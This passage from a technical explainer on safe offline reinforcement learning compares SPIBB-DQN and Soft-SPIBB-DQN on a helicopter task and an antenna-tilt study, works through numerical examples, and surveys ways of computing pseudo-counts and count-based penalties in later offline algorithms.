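It then subtracts the amount used from the budget and repeats the process, moving on to the next-worst action when it finishes the current one. Moving an amount $m$ of probability uses $m\,(e(x,a^-) + e(x,a^+))$ of the budget, because both actions' probabilities change. The public code for finite problems, *spibb.py*, also limits each move so that neither action uses more than half of the remaining budget.

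The table applies this rule to a state with the same baseline and Q-values as the earlier SPIBB-DQN example. The pseudo-counts differ slightly so that the errors are round numbers, and the budget is 0.31.

| Action | Baseline | Pseudo-count | Error | Q-value | Soft-SPIBB | SPIBB-DQN, $N_\wedge = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.4 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.3 | 25 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
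| $a_3$ | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| $a_4$ | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The worst action is $a_4$. Moving its probability to $a_1$ gains 3 points of Q-value at an error of 0.1, or 30 per unit of error, compared with 17.5 for $a_2$ and 12 for $a_3$. So $a_1$ receives the whole 0.1, despite its mediocre Q-value, because there is so much data on it. The move uses $0.1 \times (1.0 + 0.1) = 0.11$ of the budget and leaves 0.20.

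Now $a_1$ is the worst action that still has any probability, and $a_3$ offers the best gain per unit of error. Half the remaining budget is 0.10 and $a_3$ has an error of 0.5, so 0.2 of probability can move from $a_1$ to $a_3$. This uses 0.12 of the budget and leaves 0.08. Moving another 0.2 from $a_1$ to $a_2$ uses 0.06. The last move shifts 0.02 from $a_2$ to $a_3$ and leaves 0.006 of the budget unused.

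The average Q-value is now 2.5. With zero reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 2.25, between SPIBB-DQN's 1.485 and plain DQN's 3.6. Soft-SPIBB takes a larger risk on $a_3$ than SPIBB-DQN does at this threshold, because it gives a probability of 0.42 to an action with a pseudo-count of 4. If the true value of $a_3$ is only 1.0, the overestimate adds 1.13 to the Soft-SPIBB target and 0.54 to the SPIBB-DQN target.

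In return, the Soft-SPIBB target is much less sensitive to small changes in the pseudo-count. If the count for $a_3$ rises from 3 to 5, the SPIBB-DQN target with a threshold of 4 jumps from 1.485 to 3.06, while the Soft-SPIBB target rises from 2.18 to 2.31.

The exact solution for the same budget has an average Q-value of 2.93. It puts about 0.65 of the probability on $a_3$ and leaves $a_4$ with about half of its original probability. The approximate method is more cautious here because it uses a third of its budget to remove the worst action before it gets to the best one. Nadjahi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on randomly generated finite problems, where the exact method was slightly better on average, slightly worse in its worst runs and much slower.

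### Soft-SPIBB-DQN on the helicopter

Nadjahi and colleagues compared the two constraints on the helicopter task. The table shows the mean and the 10%-CVaR at each algorithm's best setting. The baseline has a mean of 2.30 and a 10%-CVaR of 1.59.

| Transitions | SPIBB-DQN | Soft-SPIBB-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.74 / 1.91 | 2.72 / 1.88 |
| 3,000 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 3.23 / 2.38 |
| 6,000 | 3.30 / 2.41 | 3.39 / 2.54 |
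| 10,000 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.61 / 2.69 |

The softer constraint helped most on the larger datasets. At 1,000 and 3,000 transitions, the two algorithms were practically level.

Simão and colleagues later found a clearer advantage for Soft-SPIBB-DQN over SPIBB-DQN, using 1,000 datasets per algorithm. At 3,000 transitions, 99.0 per cent of Soft-SPIBB-DQN policies beat the baseline's average, compared with 92.8 per cent of SPIBB-DQN policies. At 10,000 transitions, the 1 per cent quantile, which 99 per cent of policies exceeded, was 2.82 for Soft-SPIBB-DQN and 2.39 for SPIBB-DQN. The gain in reliability is therefore better established than the gain in mean performance, which was 0.14 on the smaller datasets and 0.20 on the larger ones.

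Nadjahi and colleagues also report that Soft-SPIBB-DQN was less sensitive to its parameter and more stable across dataset sizes. The settings that Simão and colleagues adopted from this work illustrate the difference. As the dataset grew from 3,000 to 10,000 transitions, the soft budget $\epsilon$ fell from 0.8 to 0.6, while the hard threshold $N_\wedge$ rose from 1 to 3. $\epsilon$ corresponds roughly to $1/\sqrt{N_\wedge}$, which fell by 42 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for $\epsilon$.

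Soft-SPIBB-DQN takes about 50 per cent longer to run and has no safety guarantee. Nadjahi and colleagues claim none for neural networks, and even their finite-state proof relies on an assumption that Scholl and colleagues showed some MDPs violate.

### When nobody knows the baseline

Both constraints need the baseline's action probabilities. If the data come from doctors or from people talking to a dialogue system, the record shows what they did but not how likely they were to do it. Simão and colleagues therefore used behavioural cloning to estimate the baseline from the dataset, and gave SPIBB this estimate in place of the true baseline.

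They tried two estimates on the helicopter. The count-based one divides the pseudo-count of each action by the total for the state:

$$\hat{\pi}_c(a|x) = \frac{\tilde{N}_\mathcal{D}(x,a)}{\sum_{a'} \tilde{N}_\mathcal{D}(x,a')}$$

If the total is zero, every action gets the same probability. The other estimate comes from a neural network that learns to predict the recorded action from the state. Simão and colleagues trained it on 80 per cent of the data and kept the version that best predicted the actions in the remaining 20 per cent.

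The table gives mean performance over 1,000 datasets. The "Policy alone" column shows the performance of the true or estimated baseline on the helicopter task without any policy improvement.

| Transitions | Baseline used | Policy alone | SPIBB-DQN | Soft-SPIBB-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | true | 2.27 | 3.34 | 3.54 |
| 10,000 | neural estimate | 1.88 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| 10,000 | count-based estimate | 1.26 | 2.75 | 3.45 |
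| 3,000 | true | 2.27 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| 3,000 | neural estimate | 1.47 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| 3,000 | count-based estimate | 1.22 | 2.23 | 2.66 |

At 10,000 transitions, the count-based estimate performs a full point worse than the true baseline. Using the estimate instead of the true baseline lowers Soft-SPIBB-DQN's performance by only 0.09, compared with 0.59 for SPIBB-DQN. Simão and colleagues describe Soft-SPIBB as more forgiving of a poor estimate but do not work out why.

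The likely reason is that hard SPIBB has to copy the estimate's mistakes. Suppose the estimate in the worked example gives the worst action, $a_4$, a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1. Because $a_4$ is rare in the data, SPIBB-DQN must then take it a fifth of the time, however low its Q-value. Soft-SPIBB takes probability from the worst action first, and with a budget of 0.31 it reduces the probability of $a_4$ to 0.045.

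This may also explain why Soft-SPIBB-DQN does better on average with the count-based estimate than with the neural one, although the count-based policy flies worse. The count-based estimate blends the baseline's behaviour over nearby states, so it gives too much probability to actions that suit those states better than the current one. This only happens with actions that have a sizeable share of the local pseudo-count. Where the total pseudo-count is large, those actions have small errors, and Soft-SPIBB can move their probability elsewhere using little of its budget. The neural estimate can give substantial probability to an action with hardly any data nearby, and correcting that mistake uses more of the budget.

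The loss of under 0.1 point applies only to the mean, and only at 10,000 transitions. At 3,000, the count-based estimate lowers the mean of Soft-SPIBB-DQN by 0.33 points, and the neural estimate lowers it by 0.51. Even on the larger datasets, the count-based estimate lowers the 1 per cent quantile of Soft-SPIBB-DQN from 2.82 to 2.09, which is below the true baseline's mean. The neural estimate lowers it to 2.47. On this evidence, the neural estimate better suits a user who cares most about avoiding a bad policy, despite its lower average.

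With small datasets, SPIBB-DQN loses most of its benefit when the baseline is unknown and has to be estimated. At 3,000 transitions, only 58 per cent of the policies trained with the neural estimate beat the true baseline's average, and 51 per cent of those trained with the count-based estimate do. The policies still outperform the estimated baseline by 0.8 to 1.0 points, but that only brings them back to roughly the level of the true baseline.

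RaMDP is the obvious alternative here because it does not need a baseline policy. At 10,000 transitions, its mean of 3.16 is higher than that of SPIBB-DQN with either estimate. However, its 1 per cent quantile is 0.23, compared with 2.15 for SPIBB-DQN with the neural estimate. At 3,000 transitions, its mean falls to 0.37.

On random finite problems, estimating the baseline did not reduce average performance and even improved it slightly. Those estimates could use exact action frequencies in each of 50 states, whereas the helicopter estimates had to generalise between states. Simão and colleagues also proved a safety theorem for estimated baselines, but it covers only finite problems. Its slack includes an extra term that shrinks as more trajectories are recorded, but no choice of $N_\wedge$ or $\epsilon$ can reduce it.

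### Tilting mobile-network antennas

In *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vannella and colleagues applied SPIBB-DQN to the downward tilt of a base station's antenna. A small tilt covers a wide area but serves fewer users at a given speed. A large tilt increases capacity near the antenna but can leave gaps in coverage further out. Each antenna also interferes with its neighbours. Operators are reluctant to let a learning algorithm experiment on a live network, so an offline method with a trusted baseline is a natural candidate.

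All the tests used a simulated city network with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. Each cell's state is four numbers between 0 and 1, for its tilt, coverage, capacity and signal quality. The agent can raise or lower the tilt by a fixed step or leave it unchanged, and the same policy controls every cell separately. With four features and three actions, the task is about as small as the helicopter task.

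Vannella and colleagues used two baselines. One was a rule-based policy that encodes engineers' knowledge and already ran in a real network. The other was a DQN that they trained in the simulator and stopped early, after 500 steps. They collected datasets of 25 to 500 transitions with each baseline and ran every experiment 20 times. The table shows the average reward over all cells, its 5%-CVaR and the average reward of the worst cell, for a dataset size and threshold of 100. Values closer to zero are better.

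| Policy | Average reward | 5%-CVaR | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.562 | −0.649 | −0.681 |
| DQN baseline | −0.327 | −0.448 | −0.527 |
| SPIBB-DQN on its data | −0.278 | −0.399 | −0.486 |
| Rule-based baseline | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| SPIBB-DQN on its data | −0.151 | −0.224 | 0.295 (as printed) |
| Best found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

SPIBB-DQN closed 87 per cent of the gap between the rule-based baseline and the best policy found, and 26 per cent of the gap for the DQN baseline. Datasets of only 50 transitions were enough to beat both baselines. The printed value of 0.295 for the worst cell must be an error, probably a missing minus sign, since the worst cell cannot do better than the average.

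The threshold $N_\wedge$ mattered much more than on the helicopter. Results from the rule-based data were very unstable as it varied, especially for the worst cell. Vannella and colleagues suggest that this is because the rule-based policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state. With exact counts, SPIBB could not improve on a fully deterministic baseline, because every other action would have a count of zero and keep its baseline probability of zero. Any improvement has to come from treating actions in nearby states as evidence, so the result depends heavily on the pseudo-count.

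The published formula for the pseudo-count is doubtful. It adds up the distances between the current state and the recorded states where the same action was taken, without converting them into similarities. Taken literally, it gives the highest counts to actions recorded in states furthest from the current one, which is the reverse of what SPIBB needs. This may be a misprint, but the paper gives no other definition.

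The paper describes the trained agent as sampling its actions from a softmax over the Q-values, whereas the original SPIBB-DQN applies the constraint both in the training targets and when the agent acts. If the experiments followed the paper's description, the baseline limited only the training targets, and the agent could take rare actions more often than the baseline did.

One result supports this reading. With 100 transitions from the DQN baseline, the trained policies beat that baseline at every threshold tested, up to 300. Two states with four features between 0 and 1 are at most 2 apart, so 100 transitions cannot give a pseudo-count above 200, even with the printed formula. At a threshold of 300, every action would therefore have counted as rare, and a policy under the SPIBB constraint would have copied the baseline instead of beating it. Alternatively, the dataset size may refer to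 time steps, each of which produces 21 transitions, one per cell.

These results are weaker evidence for baseline bootstrapping than they appear. The study includes no plain DQN trained offline on the same data, so it cannot show whether the constraint contributed to the improvement. Its safety measure is also coarse, because the worst 5 per cent of 20 runs is a single run.

Two other papers on antenna tilt describe different safeguards. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020), which has several of the same authors, uses a "safety shield" that continuously compares learning agents with safe baselines and decides which tilt changes to carry out. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues, 2023), agents train in a simulator and then adjust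 a test network in small steps, with the option of learning from new readings after each change.

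## How can visits be counted when states never repeat?

A pseudo-count rises by 1 when the agent visits a state and by less when it visits a similar one. Most methods of computing pseudo-counts come from research on exploration, where an agent seeks out unfamiliar states. A method that works well there may not suit SPIBB, which avoids unfamiliar ones.

For use in SPIBB, a pseudo-count should equal the true count in a finite problem, where states do repeat, because the threshold $N_\wedge$ and the theorem behind it refer to true counts. A record of one state-action pair should also count towards another pair only if the two lead to similar rewards and next states.

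### Adding up similar records

SPIBB-DQN's distance-based pseudo-count is a kernel estimate. For the pair $(x,a)$ and the recorded states $x_i$, the formula is:

$$\tilde{N}_\mathcal{D}(x,a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d(x,x_i)}{w}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two states, and $w$ is the distance at which similarity reaches zero. With $w = 1$, three recorded uses of the action at distances of 0, 0.4 and 1.3 contribute 1, 0.6 and 0, so the pseudo-count is 1.6.

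In a finite problem, this sum equals the true count if all distinct states are at least $w$ apart. The sum is exact on the grid of 25 squares when neighbouring squares are one unit apart and $w = 1$. But if a programmer rescales the coordinates to run from 0 to 1, as is common for neural networks, neighbouring squares are only 0.25 apart, and each visit to one counts as 0.75 of a visit to the other. If the dataset then contains "up" ten times in every square except the centre, where the agent never tried it, the centre's pseudo-count for "up" is about 123.

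Nearby states can also have very different outcomes. Suppose two helicopter states differ only in horizontal velocity, 0.85 in one and 0.95 in the other. Full forward thrust takes them to 0.95 and 1.05 on average, and the motor melts above 1. Because of the task's noise, the motor melts about 16 per cent of the time from the slower state and 84 per cent from the faster one. The distance between the states is 0.1, so with $w = 1$, twenty recorded thrusts at 0.85 give the faster state a pseudo-count of 18. That exceeds the threshold of 8 at which SPIBB-DQN became safe in its worst runs, even though the helicopter survived in most of those twenty records.

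The method's computation grows quadratically with the size of the dataset because it compares each of the $n$ next states with each of the $n$ recorded states. For 10,000 transitions, that is 100 million distances.

### The same threshold with two widths

The two original SPIBB-DQN papers give different widths for the helicopter task. Laroche and colleagues define the similarity as $\max(0, 1-d)$, so $w = 1$. Laroche and Tachet des Combes define it as $\max(0, 1-5d)$, so $w = 0.2$.

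The helicopter's state has four dimensions, so the volume of a neighbourhood grows with the fourth power of its radius. The wider neighbourhood has five times the radius and therefore $5^4 = 625$ times the volume. If the records were spread evenly, a state far from any edge would have 625 times as many within reach and a pseudo-count 625 times as high.

The edges reduce this ratio, because a neighbourhood of radius 1 extends well beyond the helicopter's state space. With 10,000 transitions spread evenly over the states and the nine actions, the average pseudo-count would be roughly 100 for $w = 1$ and roughly 0.4 for $w = 0.2$. A threshold of $N_\wedge = 5$ would then put almost no pairs in the bootstrapped set at $w = 1$ and nearly all of them at $w = 0.2$. Real flights cluster in some regions and favour some actions, so the contrast would be less extreme, but the effect of a given $N_\wedge$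 still depends on $w$.

Both papers report the same experiment with the same results at the same thresholds, so one of the formulas is probably a misprint. Nadjahi and colleagues used the narrower width in their later work on the task, so $1-d$ is more likely to be the error. Anyone who uses a threshold from these papers needs to determine the correct width first.

The width becomes harder to choose as the number of dimensions grows. In an image of 42 by 42 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a passing cloud could easily brighten 100 of the 1,764 pixels by 0.1. The new image would then be at a distance of 1 from the old one, and their similarity would be zero even with the wider kernel.

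### Reading a count from a density model

A density model trained on the states the agent has visited can assign a probability to any state. The model summarises the history, so there is no need to search the records. In 2016, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues showed how to derive a pseudo-count from any such model and computed pseudo-counts for Atari games from raw pixels.

Let $\rho$ be the probability the model assigns to a state, and let $\rho'$ be the probability it assigns after training on that state one more time. If the model behaved like a table of frequencies, with $N$ visits to this state out of a total of $n$, the two probabilities would be:

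$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

The model supplies $\rho$ and $\rho'$, which leaves two equations for the two unknowns. The first gives $n = N/\rho$. Substituting this into the second gives $\rho'(N/\rho + 1) = N + 1$, and solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For a state with 11 visits out of 1,100, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\rho' = 12/1101 \approx 0.010899$. The numerator is about 0.0098910 and the denominator about 0.00089918, so their ratio is 11. A density model that stores exact frequencies therefore reproduces the true count in a finite problem.

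Multiplying $\rho$ by the number of recorded states gives a usable count for a frequency table but not for images. With eight shades of grey, there are $8^{1764}$ possible images of 42 by 42 pixels, a number with about 1,600 digits. A model that spreads its probability over so many images gives even a familiar kind of image a tiny $\rho$, so the product would be close to zero everywhere. The formula avoids this by treating the total $n$ as an unknown, which can be far larger than the number of recorded states.

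The formula depends on a small difference between two probabilities, so it magnifies the model's errors. If $\rho'$ in the example were 0.0104 instead of 0.0109, an error of less than 5 per cent, the pseudo-count would be about 25. The pseudo-count would be infinite if $\rho'$ equalled $\rho$, and about −99 if $\rho'$ were 0.0099. The density model must therefore be learning-positive, which means that training on a state never lowers that state's probability.

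The model must also learn more slowly as data accumulate. Suppose each update moves the probability a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to 1, so that $\rho' = \rho + \alpha(1-\rho)$. The formula then simplifies to $\hat{N} = \rho(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.01, a state that makes up 1 per cent of the data has a pseudo-count of 0.99 whether it has been visited a thousand times or a million. If $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/(n+1)$, the formula gives $\rho n$, the true count.

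### Neural density models for images

Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, used PixelCNN as the density model. This neural network predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it, row by row from the top left. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. The agent has to evaluate the model twice and update it once at every step, so they used a much smaller network than the original PixelCNN and reduced each Atari frame to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey.

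A neural network does not meet the formula's conditions. PixelCNN learned best at a constant rate, or one that fell only with the square root of $n$, and an update sometimes overshot and lowered the probability of the frame it had just processed. Ostrovski and colleagues corrected for both problems after training. They started from the prediction gain, $PG = \log\rho' - \log\rho$, which gives a close approximation of the pseudo-count, $\hat{N} \approx 1/(e^{PG}-1)$. In the earlier example this gives 11.1 instead of 11. They then replaced negative gains with zero and multiplied the rest by a factor that shrinks with the number of frames $n$:

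$$\hat{N} = \frac{1}{\exp\left(c\,n^{-1/2}\max(0, PG)\right) - 1}$$

With $c = 0.1$, this worked well as an exploration bonus, an extra reward of $1/\sqrt{\hat{N}}$ that is largest for unfamiliar frames. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, DQN with this bonus scored far higher than plain DQN. Its best score also exceeded that of DQN with the earlier, simpler density model in 52 of 57 Atari games.

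The correction makes pseudo-counts unusable as counts in SPIBB. After a million frames, the factor $c\,n^{-1/2}$ is 0.0001. For a frame so unfamiliar that a single update multiplies its probability by about 150 (a prediction gain of 5), the uncorrected approximation gives a pseudo-count below 0.01, but the corrected formula gives about 2,000. Ostrovski and colleagues report that the agent performed well across one or two orders of magnitude of $c$. Exploration mainly depends on which frames are less familiar than others, whereas SPIBB compares the pseudo-count with a fixed threshold, and raising $c$ tenfold lowers the pseudo-count about tenfold.

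Replacing negative gains with zero is also riskier in SPIBB than in exploration, because a zero gain makes the pseudo-count infinite. An exploring agent only loses its bonus on that frame, but SPIBB treats the data as ample because of an optimisation error.

The game scores are only indirect evidence that the pseudo-counts were accurate. Ostrovski and colleagues found that much of the benefit on the hardest games depended on a learning rule that passes bonuses back quickly to earlier states. They also report that in *Pong*, the model's prediction error jumps whenever a distinctive green frame appears at the start of an episode, although the colour has no bearing on how to play. In SPIBB, this mistake would at least be harmless, because a low pseudo-count leads to copying the baseline.

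### Counting features separately

Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that two states should count as similar only if they share the features that determine value. Their method therefore measures similarity on the features the agent already uses to estimate values, rather than on raw images. It records how often each feature has taken each value and multiplies these frequencies to get the density. To avoid frequencies of zero, it adds half an observation for each of a binary feature's two values.

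They illustrate it with three binary features and an agent that has seen the combination (0, 1, 0) three times. Each feature value the agent has seen then has a probability of $3.5/4 = 7/8$, and each value it has not seen has a probability of $0.5/4 = 1/8$. The table extends their example by applying the pseudo-count formula to these densities.

| Features | Times seen | $\rho$ | $\rho'$ | Pseudo-count |
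|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.670 | 0.729 | 3.07 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 |

The pseudo-count for the familiar combination is close to the true count of 3, and an unseen combination gets a higher pseudo-count if it shares more features with the history. Each step updates at most one estimator per feature, so the computation per step does not grow with the dataset. Martin and colleagues rejected direct comparison with past states because its computation does grow with the dataset.

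The weakness is the assumption that features vary independently. Suppose two features always match, and the history contains 500 cases of (0, 0) and 500 of (1, 1). Each feature value has a frequency of one half, so every combination has an estimated density of one quarter and a pseudo-count of about 375. The combination (0, 1) has never occurred, yet it gets the same pseudo-count as (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have each occurred 500 times.

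Martin and colleagues prove that, for binary features, the density of a state cannot exceed its average similarity to the history, where similarity is the share of features that match. A state unlike anything in the history therefore cannot have a high density. The bound does not help here, because (0, 1) shares one of its two features with every record.

### Hashing and clusters

Hashing turns each state into a short code and counts how often each code occurs. The code can be computed by taking several random weighted sums of the state's features and keeping only their signs, one bit per sum. Similar states usually get the same code. The time needed to look up a code doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and the program can easily count state-action pairs by storing the action with the code.

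If every state in a finite problem has its own code, the counts are exact. When two states share a code, each state's count includes the other's visits. Collisions can therefore only raise the count, which is dangerous for SPIBB because it may then depart from the baseline where it has too little data.

The code also creates sharp boundaries. A simple version for the helicopter would cut each position and velocity into intervals of 0.2. This gives $5 \times 5 \times 10 \times 10 = 2{,}500$ cells and 22,500 combinations of cell and action, more than twice the number of transitions in a dataset of 10,000. States in different cells share no visits, however close they are, and all states within a cell count as identical. The velocities 0.85 and 0.95 from the earlier example would fall into the same cell, so twenty thrusts at 0.85 would count as twenty at 0.95.

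A later method, RECODE, forms the groups from the data instead of fixing them in advance. In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-Term Novelty-Based Exploration*, Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2024) use a network to compute an embedding, a list of numbers, for each state. They then count visits to clusters of states with similar embeddings. The quality of the counts depends on the embeddings, because a cluster combines visits to states with similar embeddings even if those states have opposite outcomes.

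### Prediction errors and coin flips

Random network distillation, which Laroche and colleagues list as a possible source of pseudo-counts, measures familiarity by prediction error. It uses the visited states to train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose random weights never change. The error is usually small on familiar states and larger elsewhere, and computing it doesn't require searching the history.

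On a fixed dataset, the prediction error can stop depending on how many times a state was seen. The target outputs contain no randomness, so one record is enough to learn a state's output if training repeats it often enough. Suppose a table stores a separate prediction for each state, and each update removes 1 per cent of that state's error. After 2,000 passes over the data, the error for a state seen once has fallen by a factor of more than 500 million. The method can then distinguish seen states from unseen ones, but not a state seen once from one seen a hundred times.

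Coin-flip counting solves this problem by using random labels. For every recorded visit, the program flips a coin and stores the result as +1 or −1. It then trains a network to predict the flips from the states by minimising the squared error. Because the flips are random, the network can't predict them, and its best output for a state is the average of that state's flips. The average of $N$ fair flips has an expected square of $1/N$, so inverting that expected square gives the count.

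If the coin flips for four visits to a state are +1, +1, −1 and +1, their average is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the inverse of the square is 4. Two +1s and two −1s would give an average of zero and an infinite count. The method therefore flips several coins per visit, squares each coin's average, and takes the mean of these squares before inverting. With 20 coins, this mean still has a typical error of about 30 per cent for a frequently visited state.

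Training on the same data repeatedly does not distort the counts, provided that each record keeps its original coin flips. New flips on every pass would average out to zero and make every count far too high. In a finite problem with a separate prediction for each state, the method therefore recovers the true count, apart from random error in the flips.

With a neural network, the main danger is an output too close to zero, because the formula turns small outputs into high counts. A network that fails to memorise the flips produces small outputs. An unvisited state also gets a small output if the network's outputs start near zero and training never moves them. The programmer has to start the outputs well away from zero, but training on other states may still change the outputs for unvisited states.

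### What changes with a fixed dataset

The PixelCNN and feature-space methods above count only states, which can be enough for exploration because an exploring agent looks for states it has rarely visited. SPIBB also needs counts of how often the agent took each action in a state. If a vehicle has reached a junction 1,000 times and always braked, the state count is 1,000, but the data contain no examples of accelerating there.

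One remedy is to train a separate density model for each action on the states where the agent took it. The model for a rare action then has the least data, although SPIBB most needs reliable counts for rare actions. Another option is to treat the action as one more feature in Martin and colleagues' product, but this fails badly when the baseline is competent. Suppose the data contain 500 green lights at which the baseline drove on and 500 red lights at which it waited. The colour and the action always match, like the two features in the earlier example, so the pseudo-count for driving on at a red light is about 375, while the true count is zero. A good policy adapts its actions to the state, and a model that treats state and action as independent loses that information.

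The density formula also assumes that the model trains on each state once, in the order the agent visits them. In exploration, the update that gives $\rho'$ is also the model's normal training step. With a fixed dataset, SPIBB needs counts for state-action pairs that are not the next training example, so for each pair the program must make a trial update, read off $\rho'$ and undo the update. A dataset of 10,000 transitions with nine actions needs 90,000 trial updates. This number grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset, so for large datasets this method takes less computation than the kernel.

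Neural networks normally train on the same data several times, which distorts the count. A frequency table that processes the data 2,000 times records 2,000 visits for each real one. A neural density model may memorise a state seen only once, so another update barely changes the state's probability and the pseudo-count becomes very large. However, a fixed dataset does not drift as the agent's behaviour changes, so the program can shuffle the records and spend much longer on each estimate.

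The largest difference is in the consequences of an error. RaMDP's penalty has the same form as the exploration bonus but the opposite sign, so a bias that is useful in exploration becomes harmful in RaMDP.

| Error in the pseudo-count | Exploring agent | SPIBB on a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Revisits a familiar state, and the visit raises the count | Copies the baseline and may miss an improvement |
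| Too high | Has less reason to visit an unfamiliar state, but may still reach it by chance | May choose a poorly tested action, with no new data to correct the estimate |

A pseudo-count can be too high even when each action is counted separately. Suppose the vehicle's camera produces greyscale images of 42 by 42 pixels, and the traffic light is so small that red and green differ in only four pixels, by 0.1 each. Images of otherwise identical scenes are then 0.2 apart. With $w = 1$, each of the 500 records of driving on at green counts as 0.8 of a visit to the same action at red, so the pseudo-count is 400. Unless the Q-network has learned to respond to those four pixels, it gives driving on nearly the same high value at red as at green. SPIBB-DQN then treats the action as well sampled and may drive through the red light, which the baseline never did.

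A narrower kernel does not solve the problem. At $w = 0.2$, the red light no longer counts as similar, but neither does a green light under a passing cloud. If the cloud changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each, that image is at a distance of 1. Any width large enough for the cloudy green light to contribute gives the red light even more weight.

Martin and colleagues propose choosing features for their effect on value, which would help if the lamp's colour were one of them. A network cannot easily learn from the data that the colour matters, because no record shows what happens when the vehicle drives on at red. For the same reason, testing the estimator on held-out records would not reveal the error. An engineer who knows that the colour matters can supply it as its own input and count red and green lights separately, but for most image tasks nobody has a complete list of such details.

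## What do later offline algorithms do with pseudo-counts?

Most later offline algorithms that use pseudo-counts lower the estimated value of rare actions instead of copying the baseline. They don't need the baseline's action probabilities, and they can handle continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, which SPIBB-DQN cannot list one by one. However, unlike SPIBB, they look for the policy with the highest penalised return, whether or not it is at least as good as the baseline.

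### Three ways to treat a rare pair

SPIBB copies the baseline on a rare pair. A penalty method replaces the estimated value $Q(x,a)$ with

$$Q(x,a) - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\tilde{N}_\mathcal{D}(x,a)}}$$

and then favours the action with the highest result. The penalty is the exploration bonus of *#Exploration* (2016) with its sign reversed, which is why researchers call such methods anti-exploration. A third group of methods learns a separate value estimate for each confidence level and chooses the level later.

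The four-action state from the SPIBB-DQN example shows the difference between copying and penalising. Its pseudo-counts are 50, 12, 3 and 0.5, and its estimated Q-values are 1.0, 1.5, 4.0 and −2.0. Suppose the estimates are right for every action except possibly $a_3$, which has only three records. The last two columns give the true average value of each policy in this state.

| Rule | Policy | If $a_3$ is worth 4 | If $a_3$ is worth 0 |
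|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| SPIBB, $N_\wedge = 5$ | 0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 3$ | always $a_3$ | 4.0 | 0 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 8$ | always $a_1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |

SPIBB beats the baseline by 0.2 in both cases. The weak penalty gains much more if the estimate for $a_3$ is right, but does worse than the baseline if it is wrong. The strong penalty rules out $a_3$ completely, although the baseline takes it a fifth of the time, so it does worse than the baseline when $a_3$ is good. The penalty becomes strong enough to exclude $a_3$ at a $\beta$ of about 6.9. The penalty formula does not include the baseline's probabilities, so it does not prevent either loss.

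Another option is to limit how often the policy may visit unseen state-action pairs, as Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) do in *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation*. They treat an action as unseen if it is at least a set distance from every action recorded in that state, so they need no count. $\Pi_{\leq b}$-SPIBB also limits rare actions, but it takes the limit from the baseline, whereas Cen and colleagues spread theirs evenly over all unseen actions. They report that the method keeps its high scores on several difficult benchmark tasks with only 1 per cent of the trajectories.

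### Count penalties in a learned model

Model-based offline algorithms train a network to predict the next state and reward, then improve the policy on simulated experience. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two, MOPO and MOReL, which penalise the policy for visiting states where the model is probably wrong. Both need an estimate of the model's error at each state-action pair.

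Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, derive that estimate from a count. Their algorithm, Count-MORL, trains several models and gives each its own hash code for state-action pairs. It simulates 5 or 20 steps from a recorded state and subtracts $\beta/\sqrt{\hat{n}}$ from the predicted reward at each step, where $\hat{n}$ combines the counts from the different codes. If $\hat{n}$ is zero, it subtracts $\beta$. The policy then trains on a mixture of simulated and recorded transitions.

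Count-MORL applies RaMDP's penalty to simulated transitions. It penalises whatever action the policy chooses in the simulation, including actions missing from the data, which RaMDP's DQN form can leave unpenalised.

Oddly, the printed formula can penalize a pair with no matching records less than a pair with one. If one of five codes matches a single record and the other four match none, the average count is 0.2 and the penalty is about $2.2\beta$. If none of the codes matches a record, the penalty is only $\beta$.

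Kim and Oh also let the user shift the average count up or down by half a standard deviation. They recommend the lower count when the behaviour policy is clearly poor. The lower count raises the penalty on recorded pairs but not on unseen ones, so the learned policy is more likely to choose actions outside the data. In SPIBB, a lower count instead keeps the policy closer to the baseline.

Their main theorem retains a comparison with the behaviour policy. With high probability, the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies, for every policy $\pi$,

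$$V^{\hat{\pi}} \;\geq\; V^{\pi} - \frac{2\gamma R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat{C}] + \epsilon\Big)$$

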